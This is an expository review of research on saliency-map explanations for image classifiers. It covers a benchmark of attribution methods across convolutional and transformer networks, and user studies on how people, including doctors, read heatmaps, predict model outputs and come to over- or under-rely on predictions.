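Most of these tests used convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, an August 2026 preprint by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, compared 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven newer designs that are wholly or partly transformers. It used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the object.

Their simplest measure, the pointing game, counts how often the brightest pixel of a map lies inside a box around the object. The table gives the scores for four of the eight networks, but the mean ranks are based on all eight. A rank of 1 is the best.

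| Method | Mean rank | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| VarGrad | 4.3 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.4 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 6.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
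| GradientSHAP (a form of expected gradients) | 7.3 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.6 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 9.0 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 9.5 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Two methods that need attention weights ran only on ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer. Attention rollout scored 0.64, and a version of relevance propagation for transformers scored 0.83.

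The methods' ranking varies widely between networks. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. Grad-CAM fell from a tie for first place to last. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less computation and lets every position draw on the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that this is why its last feature maps no longer show clearly where the object is. Differences between neighbouring rows of the table mean little, and SmoothGrad's lead was statistically clear only over the bottom two methods.

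A score of 1.00 is also less impressive than it looks, because the boxes are so large that a randomly chosen pixel lands inside one about 59% of the time. The researchers therefore took the gradient-based methods and the two versions of Grad-CAM and measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell within the object's exact outline. The outlines cover 18% of the image on average. On this measure, Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B dropped from 1.00 to 0.51, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

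Stability also depended on the network. Grad-CAM++ divides by a quantity that can come close to zero in a transformer where every patch attends to every other. On ViT-B/16, slightly changing the image altered Grad-CAM++'s maps by a median of 2.0 on the researchers' scale and by 523 in the worst case, while Grad-CAM's median was 0.24. Grad-CAM's average on this network also varied with the software, from 1.94 in the main comparison to 0.27 in a repeat with different code and a slightly different set-up.

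The benchmark's figures call for caution. Most results come from a single random seed, and the networks differ in size as well as design. All 22 pointing scores for two of the networks, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT, are multiples of 0.02. A test on 50 photographs would produce this pattern, but a test on 1,000 would be very unlikely to, so these scores may rest on fewer images than the paper states.

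The larger limitation is that neither measure of faithfulness reliably distinguished the methods. One measure alters random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in the output matches their attributions. Its averages ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, and it did not distinguish the methods. Each set contained 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, which may be too few to affect the output noticeably. The other measure separated the methods somewhat better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. Grad-CAM's score on it also changed from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on another network.

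Nishankar and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM as a default that needs little compute for vision transformers, except those with EfficientViT's kind of attention. They base this mainly on how often Grad-CAM's maps fall on the object, not on evidence that the network relied on the marked area.

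## What non-experts understand from a heatmap

Even a faithful map helps only if the viewer draws the right conclusions from it. Researchers usually test this by asking people to predict what a classifier will do with new images, since someone who understands the classifier should be able to do that. Asking people whether they understand makes their understanding look better than the prediction test does.

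### What people read into the colours

A viewer who sees a heatmap of a fox with red over the ears could easily draw three conclusions that the map doesn't support: that the classifier looks for pointed ears, that the label is right, since the red is on the animal, and that the classifier recognises other foxes by their ears too. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) regard the gap between "where" and "what" as a basic limit of saliency maps, since a map that marks the ears doesn't show what about them matters.

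Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested directly whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They used explanations of health predictions, not heatmaps of images. Their 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79% of them had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of simple models that predict a person's risk of chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI):

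- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model
- a plot of how the prediction changes with two of the measurements
- a sentence describing a change that would have led to a low-risk prediction
- the structure of the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation settled one statement but not the other.

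The bar chart is most like a heatmap, because it shows how much each measurement matters but not in which direction. With the bar chart, 68% of participants correctly judged the statement that could be checked against it. Far fewer recognised when the chart didn't give enough information to judge a statement. The highest share was 39%, for the statement that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, and random guessing would give 33%.

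People who read too much into the bar chart were also more confident than people who recognised its limits. Participants who did well on statements about what the explanations showed did not do significantly better on statements about what they did not show.

A heatmap of absolute values leaves out the same information as the bar chart, because red can mark evidence for or against a class. The experiment doesn't show how often people make this mistake with images. But Xuan and colleagues used models simple enough to explain without approximation, so their results do show that people can misread even an exact explanation.

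They also conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are more misleading, but their results support this only weakly. People understood the bar chart and the plot best and the model's structure least. But on the statements that went beyond the explanation, people did not do significantly worse with the chart or the plot than with the structure. They did significantly worse only with the sentence about a possible change.

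Some evidence from outside image classification also suggests that people draw general conclusions about a model from explanations of single predictions. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people did this and overestimated how much they had understood.

### How the drawing affects what looks right

People have to judge whether a saliency map falls on the object before they can conclude anything from it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found that this judgment depends partly on how the software draws the map. Their 90 participants were college students and people recruited online, with little or unknown background in AI. One group of 30 saw Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, another as contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a third as masks that show only the pixels above a cut-off.

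For each of 60 photographs, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different display settings, such as a higher or lower cut-off, and selected the versions that captured the object well. Zhao and colleagues chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because display settings should matter little when the fit is obviously good or bad.

People accepted more versions as the computed overlap between map and object increased, but acceptance rose almost twice as steeply for heatmaps and contours as for masks. This is probably because a viewer can discount a faint area of a heatmap, while a mask shows everything above the cut-off as equally important.

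Participants were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended past the object's edges, and 2.4 when it missed much of the object. This tolerance favours Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid tends to produce large blobs.

The best cut-off depended on the map. For maps that covered too much, people preferred a high cut-off, which shrinks the visible area. Zhao and colleagues built a tool that predicts how likely people are to accept a map at each setting. A designer could use it to avoid misleading displays or to find the setting that makes a poor map look good.

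The experiment did not measure what people believed about the classifier. The maps came from the network's five most probable labels for each photograph, so at least some maps explained wrong labels. A map for a wrong label can still cover the object well, like the map of the octopus that a network labelled "eel".

### Predicting the output from example maps

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the first controlled tests of whether saliency maps help people predict a convolutional network's output. The researchers recruited 64 people with a technical background but did not check how much they knew about machine learning.

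Participants saw 14 new photographs. For seven of them, they predicted whether the network would detect a cat, and for the other seven, whether it would detect a horse. Each photograph came with 12 similar examples and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, next to each example. Nobody saw a map of the new photographs. Participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct answer.

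People who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. Over 14 photographs, that is a gain of less than one correct answer, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The network was right about only 6 of the 14 photographs, but participants expected it to be right 67.3% of the time. They correctly predicted 79.4% of the outcomes when the network found an animal that was there, but 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one. The low scores suggest that participants imagined the network seeing what they saw.

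A person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, better than either group, because the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants had no way of knowing this. The score of 60.7% is therefore a poor measure of their understanding, and the result depends heavily on which photographs the researchers choose.

The maps changed what people paid attention to. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features they thought the network relied on. With maps, 83.9% of the features participants named were parts of the animal or things close to it, such as legs, outline or a saddle. Without maps, the figure was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned the background, the colours or the quality of the picture.

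This shift may not be an improvement. Brightness or contrast can affect a classifier, but a map can't mark them at particular pixels, so it may lead people to ignore them. Maps also helped little when the network missed an object. If it fails to recognize a horse, for example, the map for "horse" is nearly empty and can't show what the network would have needed to recognize it.

Comparing several maps can sometimes help a reader work out what feature the network is using, as well as where it is in the image. In one photograph of a train, the map marked the rails. In another photograph, which the network had wrongly labelled "train", it marked lines that looked like rails. The two maps suggest that the network recognises trains partly by their rails. This is a guess, but a person could test it on new pictures.

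The maps themselves may partly explain the participants' weak results. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose relevance propagation over LIME because most people in their pilot tests preferred maps that follow the outlines of objects. In other tests, several forms of relevance propagation produced maps that hardly depended on the network's later layers. If the maps in this study did not reflect the network well, even a careful reader could not have learned much from them.

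### Two tasks where maps helped and one where they didn't

Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They collected data from 1,150 people, excluded uncooperative participants, and analysed the remaining 723, about 240 for each of three tasks.

Each participant completed three tasks. In each task, they studied five pictures with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Some participants also saw a saliency map with each picture they studied, always from the same method, but nobody saw maps for the new pictures. Otherwise a method could score well by giving away the answer. For example, a map that was red for one class and blue for the other would let participants predict perfectly without learning how the network works.

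One comparison group saw no maps, and the other saw maps that mark whatever stands out in a picture, without using the network. If any coloured map helped by making people concentrate harder, these maps would help too.

The tasks differed in the kind of evidence that the network used:

- **Huskies and wolves:** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and was wrong about half of the pictures shown.
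- **Leaves:** The network sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so they had to notice finer details such as the veins or the edge.
- **Foxes:** The network confused kit foxes with red foxes in half of the pictures shown.

The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests.

| Map shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
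|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

In the husky task, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. In the leaf task, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

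Grad-CAM's large lead in the husky task makes sense, because a coarse blob is enough to distinguish the snow from the dog. A blob helps less with leaf veins. But the methods differed little in the leaf task, and Grad-CAM was less than one percentage point below Integrated Gradients, which did reach significance.

Colin and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. People with uninformative maps did worse than people without maps in the husky and fox tasks, but slightly better in the leaf task. With 30 people per group and 21 test pictures each, chance alone typically produces a difference of almost 3 percentage points between two groups. The data better support the finding that the uninformative maps did not help much, so the large gains in the husky task came from what the other maps showed about the network.

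They attribute the failure with foxes to the gap between "where" and "what". If a map marks a fox's face for both classes, the viewer can't tell from it what makes the network predict one over the other. They measured how visually similar the highlighted regions of the two classes were. The regions were most similar for the foxes, and maps were generally less useful when the regions were more similar.

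This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks. Anything else that set the foxes apart, such as the network's high error rate on this pair, might also have contributed. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) also concludes that maps can reveal biases in simple situations but fail in complex ones. He was one of the researchers in the experiment, so the thesis is not independent confirmation.

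### Feeling sure and being right

Most people who see a heatmap believe they know how to use it. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues asked 166 graduates in information or communication technology to evaluate a ResNet-50 using maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. About half had no experience with saliency maps. All of them read an explanation of the maps and had to answer three questions about it correctly before continuing.

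After two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use saliency maps to evaluate a classifier. Participants then saw three photographs with their maps for each of 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they estimated what percentage of its photographs the network classifies correctly and predicted whether it would classify each of six more photographs correctly.

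| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated class accuracy | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

If the network classified 80% of a class correctly, an error of 18 points means a guess of 62% or 98%. Grad-CAM's advantage was statistically significant over both other methods for estimates of class accuracy, but only over LIME for single photographs.

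The 37% error rate on single photographs is lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss, but it may be higher than the error rate from always answering "correct". A standard ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the photographs were typical, always answering "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

Kares and colleagues didn't test a group without maps, so their experiment can't show whether the maps helped. People might have done just as well with the photographs alone. The participants also weren't typical non-experts, since they had relevant degrees and had passed a test on the instructions. The researchers suspect that a broader public would do worse.

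Grad-CAM may also have benefited from how the researchers presented it. They laid its heatmaps over a clearly visible photograph, but the photograph was faint in the LIME maps and missing from the guided backpropagation maps. Everyone could see the original photograph above the map, but people in the LIME and guided backpropagation groups had to match the map to it in their heads.

The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the maps or in their trust in the maps and the classifier. The Grad-CAM group rated its satisfaction 4.0 out of 5 on average. Researchers could not have told from such ratings which maps led to better predictions.

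People's confidence also didn't match their performance in the earlier cat and horse experiment. Those with maps made slightly better predictions than those without, but were no more confident. Because people can be either overconfident or underconfident, their confidence is a poor guide to whether a heatmap has taught them anything.

### Automatic scores and human performance

Automatic measures can't yet predict which maps help people, so developers still need user studies, despite the expense. Colin and colleagues compared how useful the six methods they tested were with how well those methods scored in the deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and if anything slightly less. Some of the least useful methods in the husky and leaf tasks had among the best deletion scores.

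Faithful maps may still be useful to people despite this result. Deletion is an unreliable measure of faithfulness that can give random noise a good rank, so the mismatch could come from the measure as easily as from the readers. A map can also be faithful but too complicated to learn from. In the husky task, the simplest maps, meaning those whose image files compressed the most, tended to be the most useful, but the leaf task gave no clear result.

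In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, guided backpropagation did best on four of seven automatic measures, but people did better with Grad-CAM. The measures also contradicted one another. The guided backpropagation maps ranked as the simplest of the three on one measure of complexity and the most complicated on another.

The researchers then checked whether people estimated class accuracy more closely for classes whose maps had better scores. They tested seven measures for each of the three methods, or 21 combinations. Twelve showed a significant relationship, but in seven of these, better scores went with worse estimates. The most promising measures were deletion and the share of the map's attribution inside a box around the object. Each had the expected relationship for two of the three methods.

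Even these relationships are uncertain, because all participants saw the same 12 classes. If the maps of two easy classes happened to fall neatly on the object, every participant's estimates would repeat that coincidence, and with dozens of people in each group it could look like strong evidence. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes.

Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. This seems poor advice, because guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test on ordinary photographs, and that failure should matter more to an auditor than a good deletion score.

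### Recognising a picture from a cut-out

Researchers can also study what people get from a map by hiding everything except the pixels it ranks highest. In the lighthouse experiments, Müller and colleagues showed people these cut-outs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes, and measured how quickly and accurately they named the class. Grad-CAM cut-outs were easy to recognise for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, while XRAI cut-outs showed the opposite pattern.

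The difference probably has to do with how people recognise each kind of picture. To identify a lighthouse, people need to see a particular part of it, and a cut-out that misses the lamp may not help. A desert is recognisable from its overall appearance, so almost any large piece will do. When Müller and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of the cut-outs, the ratings matched the performance results, so people in this study could tell which maps were useful to them.

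Connected areas also seem to help. In a 2021 comparison of four methods by Lu and colleagues, cited by Müller and colleagues, people classified pictures more accurately from connected areas than from scattered pixels. The automatic measures of faithfulness again gave different results.

People aren't always good judges of what others need to see. Zhang and colleagues (2019) revealed pictures of scenes piece by piece, and viewers needed fewer pieces to recognise a scene when the order came from a network's saliency map than when other people chose it. Those people had put the main object first and neglected the surroundings, which are important for recognition.

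A person can recognise a cut-out without understanding the classifier. If a map keeps the lamp of a lighthouse, people can name the picture even if the classifier relied on the sea. Müller and colleagues therefore tested the network on the same cut-outs. Largely the same Grad-CAM and XRAI cut-outs were easy for the network as for people, but this was not true of cut-outs based on people's eye movements or drawings. People and the network can evidently need different parts of a picture to recognise it.

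### When a different method would have given a different map

We can learn little from these experiments about what non-experts do when two maps conflict. Colin et al. and Kares et al. showed each participant maps from only one method, and the experiments on cats and horses and on drawing styles used only one method in total. The data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations often relied on intuition or a method's reputation, but they were looking at tables of numbers and knew the methods.

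The choice of method matters even to people who see only one map. In the husky task, everyone was learning about the same network, but people with plain gradient maps did not do significantly better than people without maps. They could not have known that Grad-CAM would have made the network's reliance on the background much easier to notice.

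## How heatmaps change trust and decisions

In the experiments on huskies, leaves and foxes, people studied heatmaps to learn how a classifier works. In other settings, a heatmap comes with a prediction that someone has to accept or reject. For example, a doctor might see a chest X-ray labeled "pneumonia", with part of one lung highlighted in red, and have to decide whether the patient has the disease.

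Overreliance means accepting a prediction that is wrong. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a model and the model's actual performance. Calibration can be good on average but poor for single cases. Suppose a classifier labels 7 of 10 X-rays correctly. A doctor who gives every prediction a 70% chance of being right is well calibrated on average, but can't tell which three to reject. To improve decisions, a heatmap has to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and a general rise or fall in trust doesn't do that.

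### Benefits, costs and null effects

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared people's performance with and without maps. Müller counted better performance with maps in 26 of them (55%), worse performance in 14 (30%) and no detectable difference in 33 (70%). These counts add up to 73 because one study can report several results. If maps helped people overall but made them worse in a single condition, the study counts as both better and worse. At least 12 studies must have found both better performance and no detectable difference, since 26 and 33 add up to 59, which is 12 more than 47. The percentages therefore don't give the chance that a map will help, and subtracting the worse results from the better ones would be meaningless.

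The counts also don't reflect how large the effects were or how well the researchers measured them. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Some of the benefits and harms may be due to chance, and some studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect a real one.

### Judging the model or judging the image

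The effect of a map depended heavily on the task. In some studies people judged the model, for example by predicting its output. In others they judged the image with the model's help, for example by naming a bird or looking for a tumour. Müller found that maps helped people judge the model mainly when the model's prediction was wrong, and helped them judge the image mainly when the prediction was right.

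Yang and colleagues, whose experiments Müller reviews, suggest a reason for the first half of this pattern. People tend to assume that pictures they find easy are also easy for a classifier. If a network mislabels an ordinary photograph of a dog and the map highlights the grass, viewers can see that the network may fail where they wouldn't. The map adds little when the network is right, because viewers already expected that. The benefit disappears when the maps for right and wrong predictions look alike, as Müller thinks happened with the foxes.

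When people judge the image, a map serves more to direct their attention. Müller notes that simple highlights had the same effect in older research on visual inspection, where they helped if the technical system was right and did harm if it was wrong. The review's evidence for saliency maps is thin, consisting of one study of eye images and four in which people learned to tell similar classes apart. Those four were about features that the classifier used successfully, so they don't compare right predictions with wrong ones. Two of them also asked people to predict the classifier's output, which Müller elsewhere counts as judging the model.

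In many image tasks, maps made no difference. In a 2020 study that Müller cites, Chu and colleagues asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces. Maps didn't improve the estimates, and distorting them made no difference. Most people already know to look at the wrinkles, and a map can't help with the hard part, which is turning wrinkles into a number of years.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

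Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested directly whether saliency maps help people spot wrong labels. They recruited 320 lay users online and asked them whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. About half the users judged photographs from all of ImageNet's classes, mostly everyday things, and the other half judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the network's confidence in it, and a short definition and three sample photographs of the labelled class.

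One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which optimises a mask whose area the user fixes in advance. A fourth group saw a map of what stands out in the picture, computed without the classifier. Instead of a map, the last group saw the three training photographs of the labelled class that were most similar to the picture in the network's internal features.

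On the ImageNet photographs, people shown similar images judged 76.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 73.9% for those shown Extremal Perturbation maps, 72.6% for those shown Grad-CAM maps and 72.4% for those shown only the confidence score. Accuracy was significantly higher with similar images than with Grad-CAM, and did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map.

On dog images, people with only the confidence score did best, at 61.7%. Grad-CAM users reached 60.6%, people shown similar images 57.2% and Extremal Perturbation users 56.7%. The last two scores were significantly worse than the score without an explanation. They support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that visual explanations hurt performance on dog images, but Grad-CAM's deficit of about one point could easily be chance.

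None of these dog scores is good. Two thirds of the labels in the experiment were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, though the participants had no way of knowing how many were wrong. Half of the wrong labels were caused by tiny changes the researchers had made to the pixels to mislead the classifier.

The overall scores also don't show how the maps affected people's answers. The next table shows how often people accepted right and wrong labels for unaltered photographs. These rates are calculated from the accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues report, since anyone who misjudged a wrong label had accepted it.

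| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, right labels accepted | ImageNet, wrong labels accepted | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Map made without the classifier | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
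| Three similar images | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

For dogs, Grad-CAM raised acceptance of both right and wrong labels by between two and three points, so the gap between the two rates stayed at about 17 points. Extremal Perturbation produced overreliance in the strict sense, because it raised acceptance by 9 points for wrong labels and only 4 for right ones, narrowing the gap to less than 12 points. On the ImageNet photographs, the maps made little difference, while the similar images helped people both to accept right labels and to reject wrong ones.

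More "yes" answers are an improvement only if the model is right often enough. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how each group would have done on unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are correct. On dogs, the people with similar images would have come first, at 82.9%, although they came second to last in the full experiment. They would also have beaten a simple automatic rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 50%, which is right 81.1% of the time. An explanation that only makes people say "yes" more often can therefore look helpful in an experiment where most predictions are right.

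On the ImageNet photographs in their natural proportions, people who saw any of the three kinds of map scored about 87% to 89%, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence score. But one kind of map was computed without the classifier, so the gain is poor evidence that people learned anything from what the network had relied on.

The similar images worked on everyday objects because they gave people something to compare. In one example, the network labelled a bird "lorikeet", but the bird lacked the distinctive blue and orange pattern of the lorikeets in the training photographs. A heatmap tends to mark the main object whether the label is right or wrong, and here it marked the bird. The comparison backfired on dogs because the training photographs often showed a breed that lay users couldn't distinguish from the right one.

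Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM scored 68.0%, and the six who used similar images scored 76.7%. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but nothing suggests that knowing how Grad-CAM works made its maps more useful for this task.

How well a map located the object didn't predict how useful the map was either. For correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.22 between people's accuracy and the Grad-CAM map's overlap with a box around the object. Nearly all the other correlations between localisation scores and accuracy were close to zero. Many people made the right decision even when the map missed most of the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

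### How a sensible map can mislead

People tend to conclude that a prediction is right when the map marks an informative part of the picture. Müller lists five studies, including the one on ImageNet and dogs, in which maps increased agreement with the model without making people more accurate. In one of them, well-placed maps made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, so a better-looking map can make overreliance worse.

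*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. According to Müller, maps led people to believe wrong predictions, probably because the maps for wrong predictions looked almost the same as those for right ones. People reported more trust in the model but did not work better with it.

The second task in *HIVE* is an example of a weak comparison. Participants saw a picture with four maps, each for a different class, and had to choose the right one. The classes had names like "class 1" and "class 2", so the maps were the only clue. People did better than random guessing overall, though not with every method for both right and wrong predictions. This shows that the maps contained some information about the classes, but the task didn't test whether maps help someone who can read the labels.

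Müller's list contains several other biases:

- **Trust in the wrong cases:** In a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues, maps made people agree more often with predictions the model was unsure of and less often with confident ones, which is the opposite of calibration.
- **Copied errors:** People sometimes repeated the model's mistakes, particularly when the maps were easy to use.
- **Missed evidence:** In a study with experienced chess players, people tended to overlook important positions that the map had failed to mark.
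- **Misjudged features:** People assumed that marked features mattered if the prediction was right and didn't matter if it was wrong, although a map marks what influenced the prediction in either case.
- **Extra effort:** Maps slowed people down in some studies and overloaded them with information. Professional developers had this problem too.

Most of these biases appear in only a few studies each, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how often. The increase in agreement has the broadest support, but its size varies a great deal. On the unaltered dog photographs, total acceptance rose from 66.7% to 69.1% with Grad-CAM and to 73.3% with Extremal Perturbation, while on the ImageNet photographs neither method raised it by more than two percentage points.

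### Doctors who know the subject

A lay user may accept a wrong dog breed because they know little about dogs, but heatmaps can also mislead doctors trained to read medical images. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, doctors looked for a disease in eye images. Müller reports that heatmaps improved their diagnoses only when the disease was present, and led them to diagnose it in healthy eyes.

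One possible reason is the usual colour scaling, which gives even the map of a healthy eye a red spot that a doctor may take for a sign of disease. The combined result also resembles the Grad-CAM result on dogs. If doctors become more willing to say "disease", they will find more real cases and raise more false alarms, even if they are no better at telling sick eyes from healthy ones.

Other experts gained little from maps in their own field. Müller cites two more studies of medical images, in which maps generally didn't help, and a study in which maps didn't make experts more accurate at classifying sonar images of mines. When people with maps did better than the model alone, the maps were not necessarily the reason. In the eye study, doctors who saw the model's predictions without maps improved similarly.

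### Heatmaps compared with written explanations

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with explanations in words. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with the help of a model's suggestion, such as "pneumonia". The suggestion came with no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a Grad-CAM map for 20, a short text generated by the model for 20, and both the map and the text for 20. It was right for 70% of the X-rays.

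Average accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the model's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only the text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only the map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Across all cases, participants who saw only the text agreed with the model 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. In this study, the overreliance came from the written explanations rather than the heatmaps.

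The participants didn't notice the problem. After the experiment they ranked the text first on average and the map last, behind no explanation. They had been told that each condition used a different model. The researchers had made all four models equally accurate, but participants thought the one with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with texts. A heatmap can therefore lower trust as well as raise it, whether or not the model's performance justifies the change.

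Whether a map helped or harmed depended on the combination of map and suggestion. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. For a map, such a rating measures something close to plausibility, not faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four possible cases:

| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
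|---|---|---|
| Better explanation | supports a right answer | supports a wrong answer |
| Worse explanation | casts doubt on a right answer | casts doubt on a wrong answer |

In the two cases where the explanation was misleading (top right and bottom left), maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. In the other two cases, maps combined with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, though elsewhere the paper reports this gain as 4.3 points. The gain remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, but some other effects did not.

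The participants apparently used the maps to judge whether the model's predictions were plausible. When they correctly disagreed with the model, they rated maps that made less medical sense as more useful. This is a reasonable way to use a map if sensible maps usually accompany correct predictions. A doctor with a single X-ray can't check whether they do, because that requires knowing the correct diagnosis. A hospital or manufacturer could find out by having radiologists rate the maps for a large set of X-rays with known diagnoses.

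Kayser and colleagues chose X-rays so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. In ordinary use, a wrong suggestion usually comes with a worse explanation, so maps may mislead people less often than they did in the experiment. Maps also slowed participants down, from 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation to 39.6 with a map and 43.1 with a map and a text.

### Telling people about the model's limits

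Better instructions might help calibrate trust if maps alone don't. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, in a sample stratified by sex, age and region. Each participant looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, along with a classifier's score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They also saw a second score for how familiar that kind of picture was to the model, and a smoothed Integrated Gradients map with an outline drawn by an expert.

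Before the task, the researchers divided the participants into five groups. One group received only basic information. Three others also saw examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth saw one of each and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can greatly change the prediction and the map, even though the lesion is the same. For each picture, participants then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The people who best estimated the model's accuracy over the 15 pictures earned a bonus.

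The group with the warning trusted single predictions more than the group with basic information, with average ratings of 0.73 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimated accuracy was also higher, by 0.059. Both differences were statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for people's general trust in AI. A questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed no difference that remained significant after this adjustment.

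The warning itself may explain only a small part of this, because the group that received it also saw examples, which the basic group did not. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning. That group's average trust was only about 0.02 lower, which was not a significant difference.

To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues calculated how far people's judgments were from six measures of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the pictures a participant saw. The warning group differed significantly from the basic group on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. No other comparison with the basic group was as consistent. The researchers had predicted that the warning would calibrate trust best. They consider this partly confirmed but call the differences inconsistent. The 0.06 increase in trust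 is an improvement only for people who trusted the model too little.

Ventura and colleagues also argue that the pictures people saw mattered more than the instructions. There were five sets of 15 pictures, and the model did better on some than on others. Differences between the sets explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust was calibrated, while the instructions explained about 3%. The researchers infer from this that people noticed how good the predictions were.

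That inference is doubtful, because the sets would explain much of the variation even if people had noticed nothing. Suppose everyone rates every prediction at 70%, and the model's accuracy is 60% on one set and 75% on another. People are then off by 10 points on the first set and 5 on the second, only because the model's accuracy differs. A fairer test is whether the ratings themselves differed between sets. They did, but the sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in trust.

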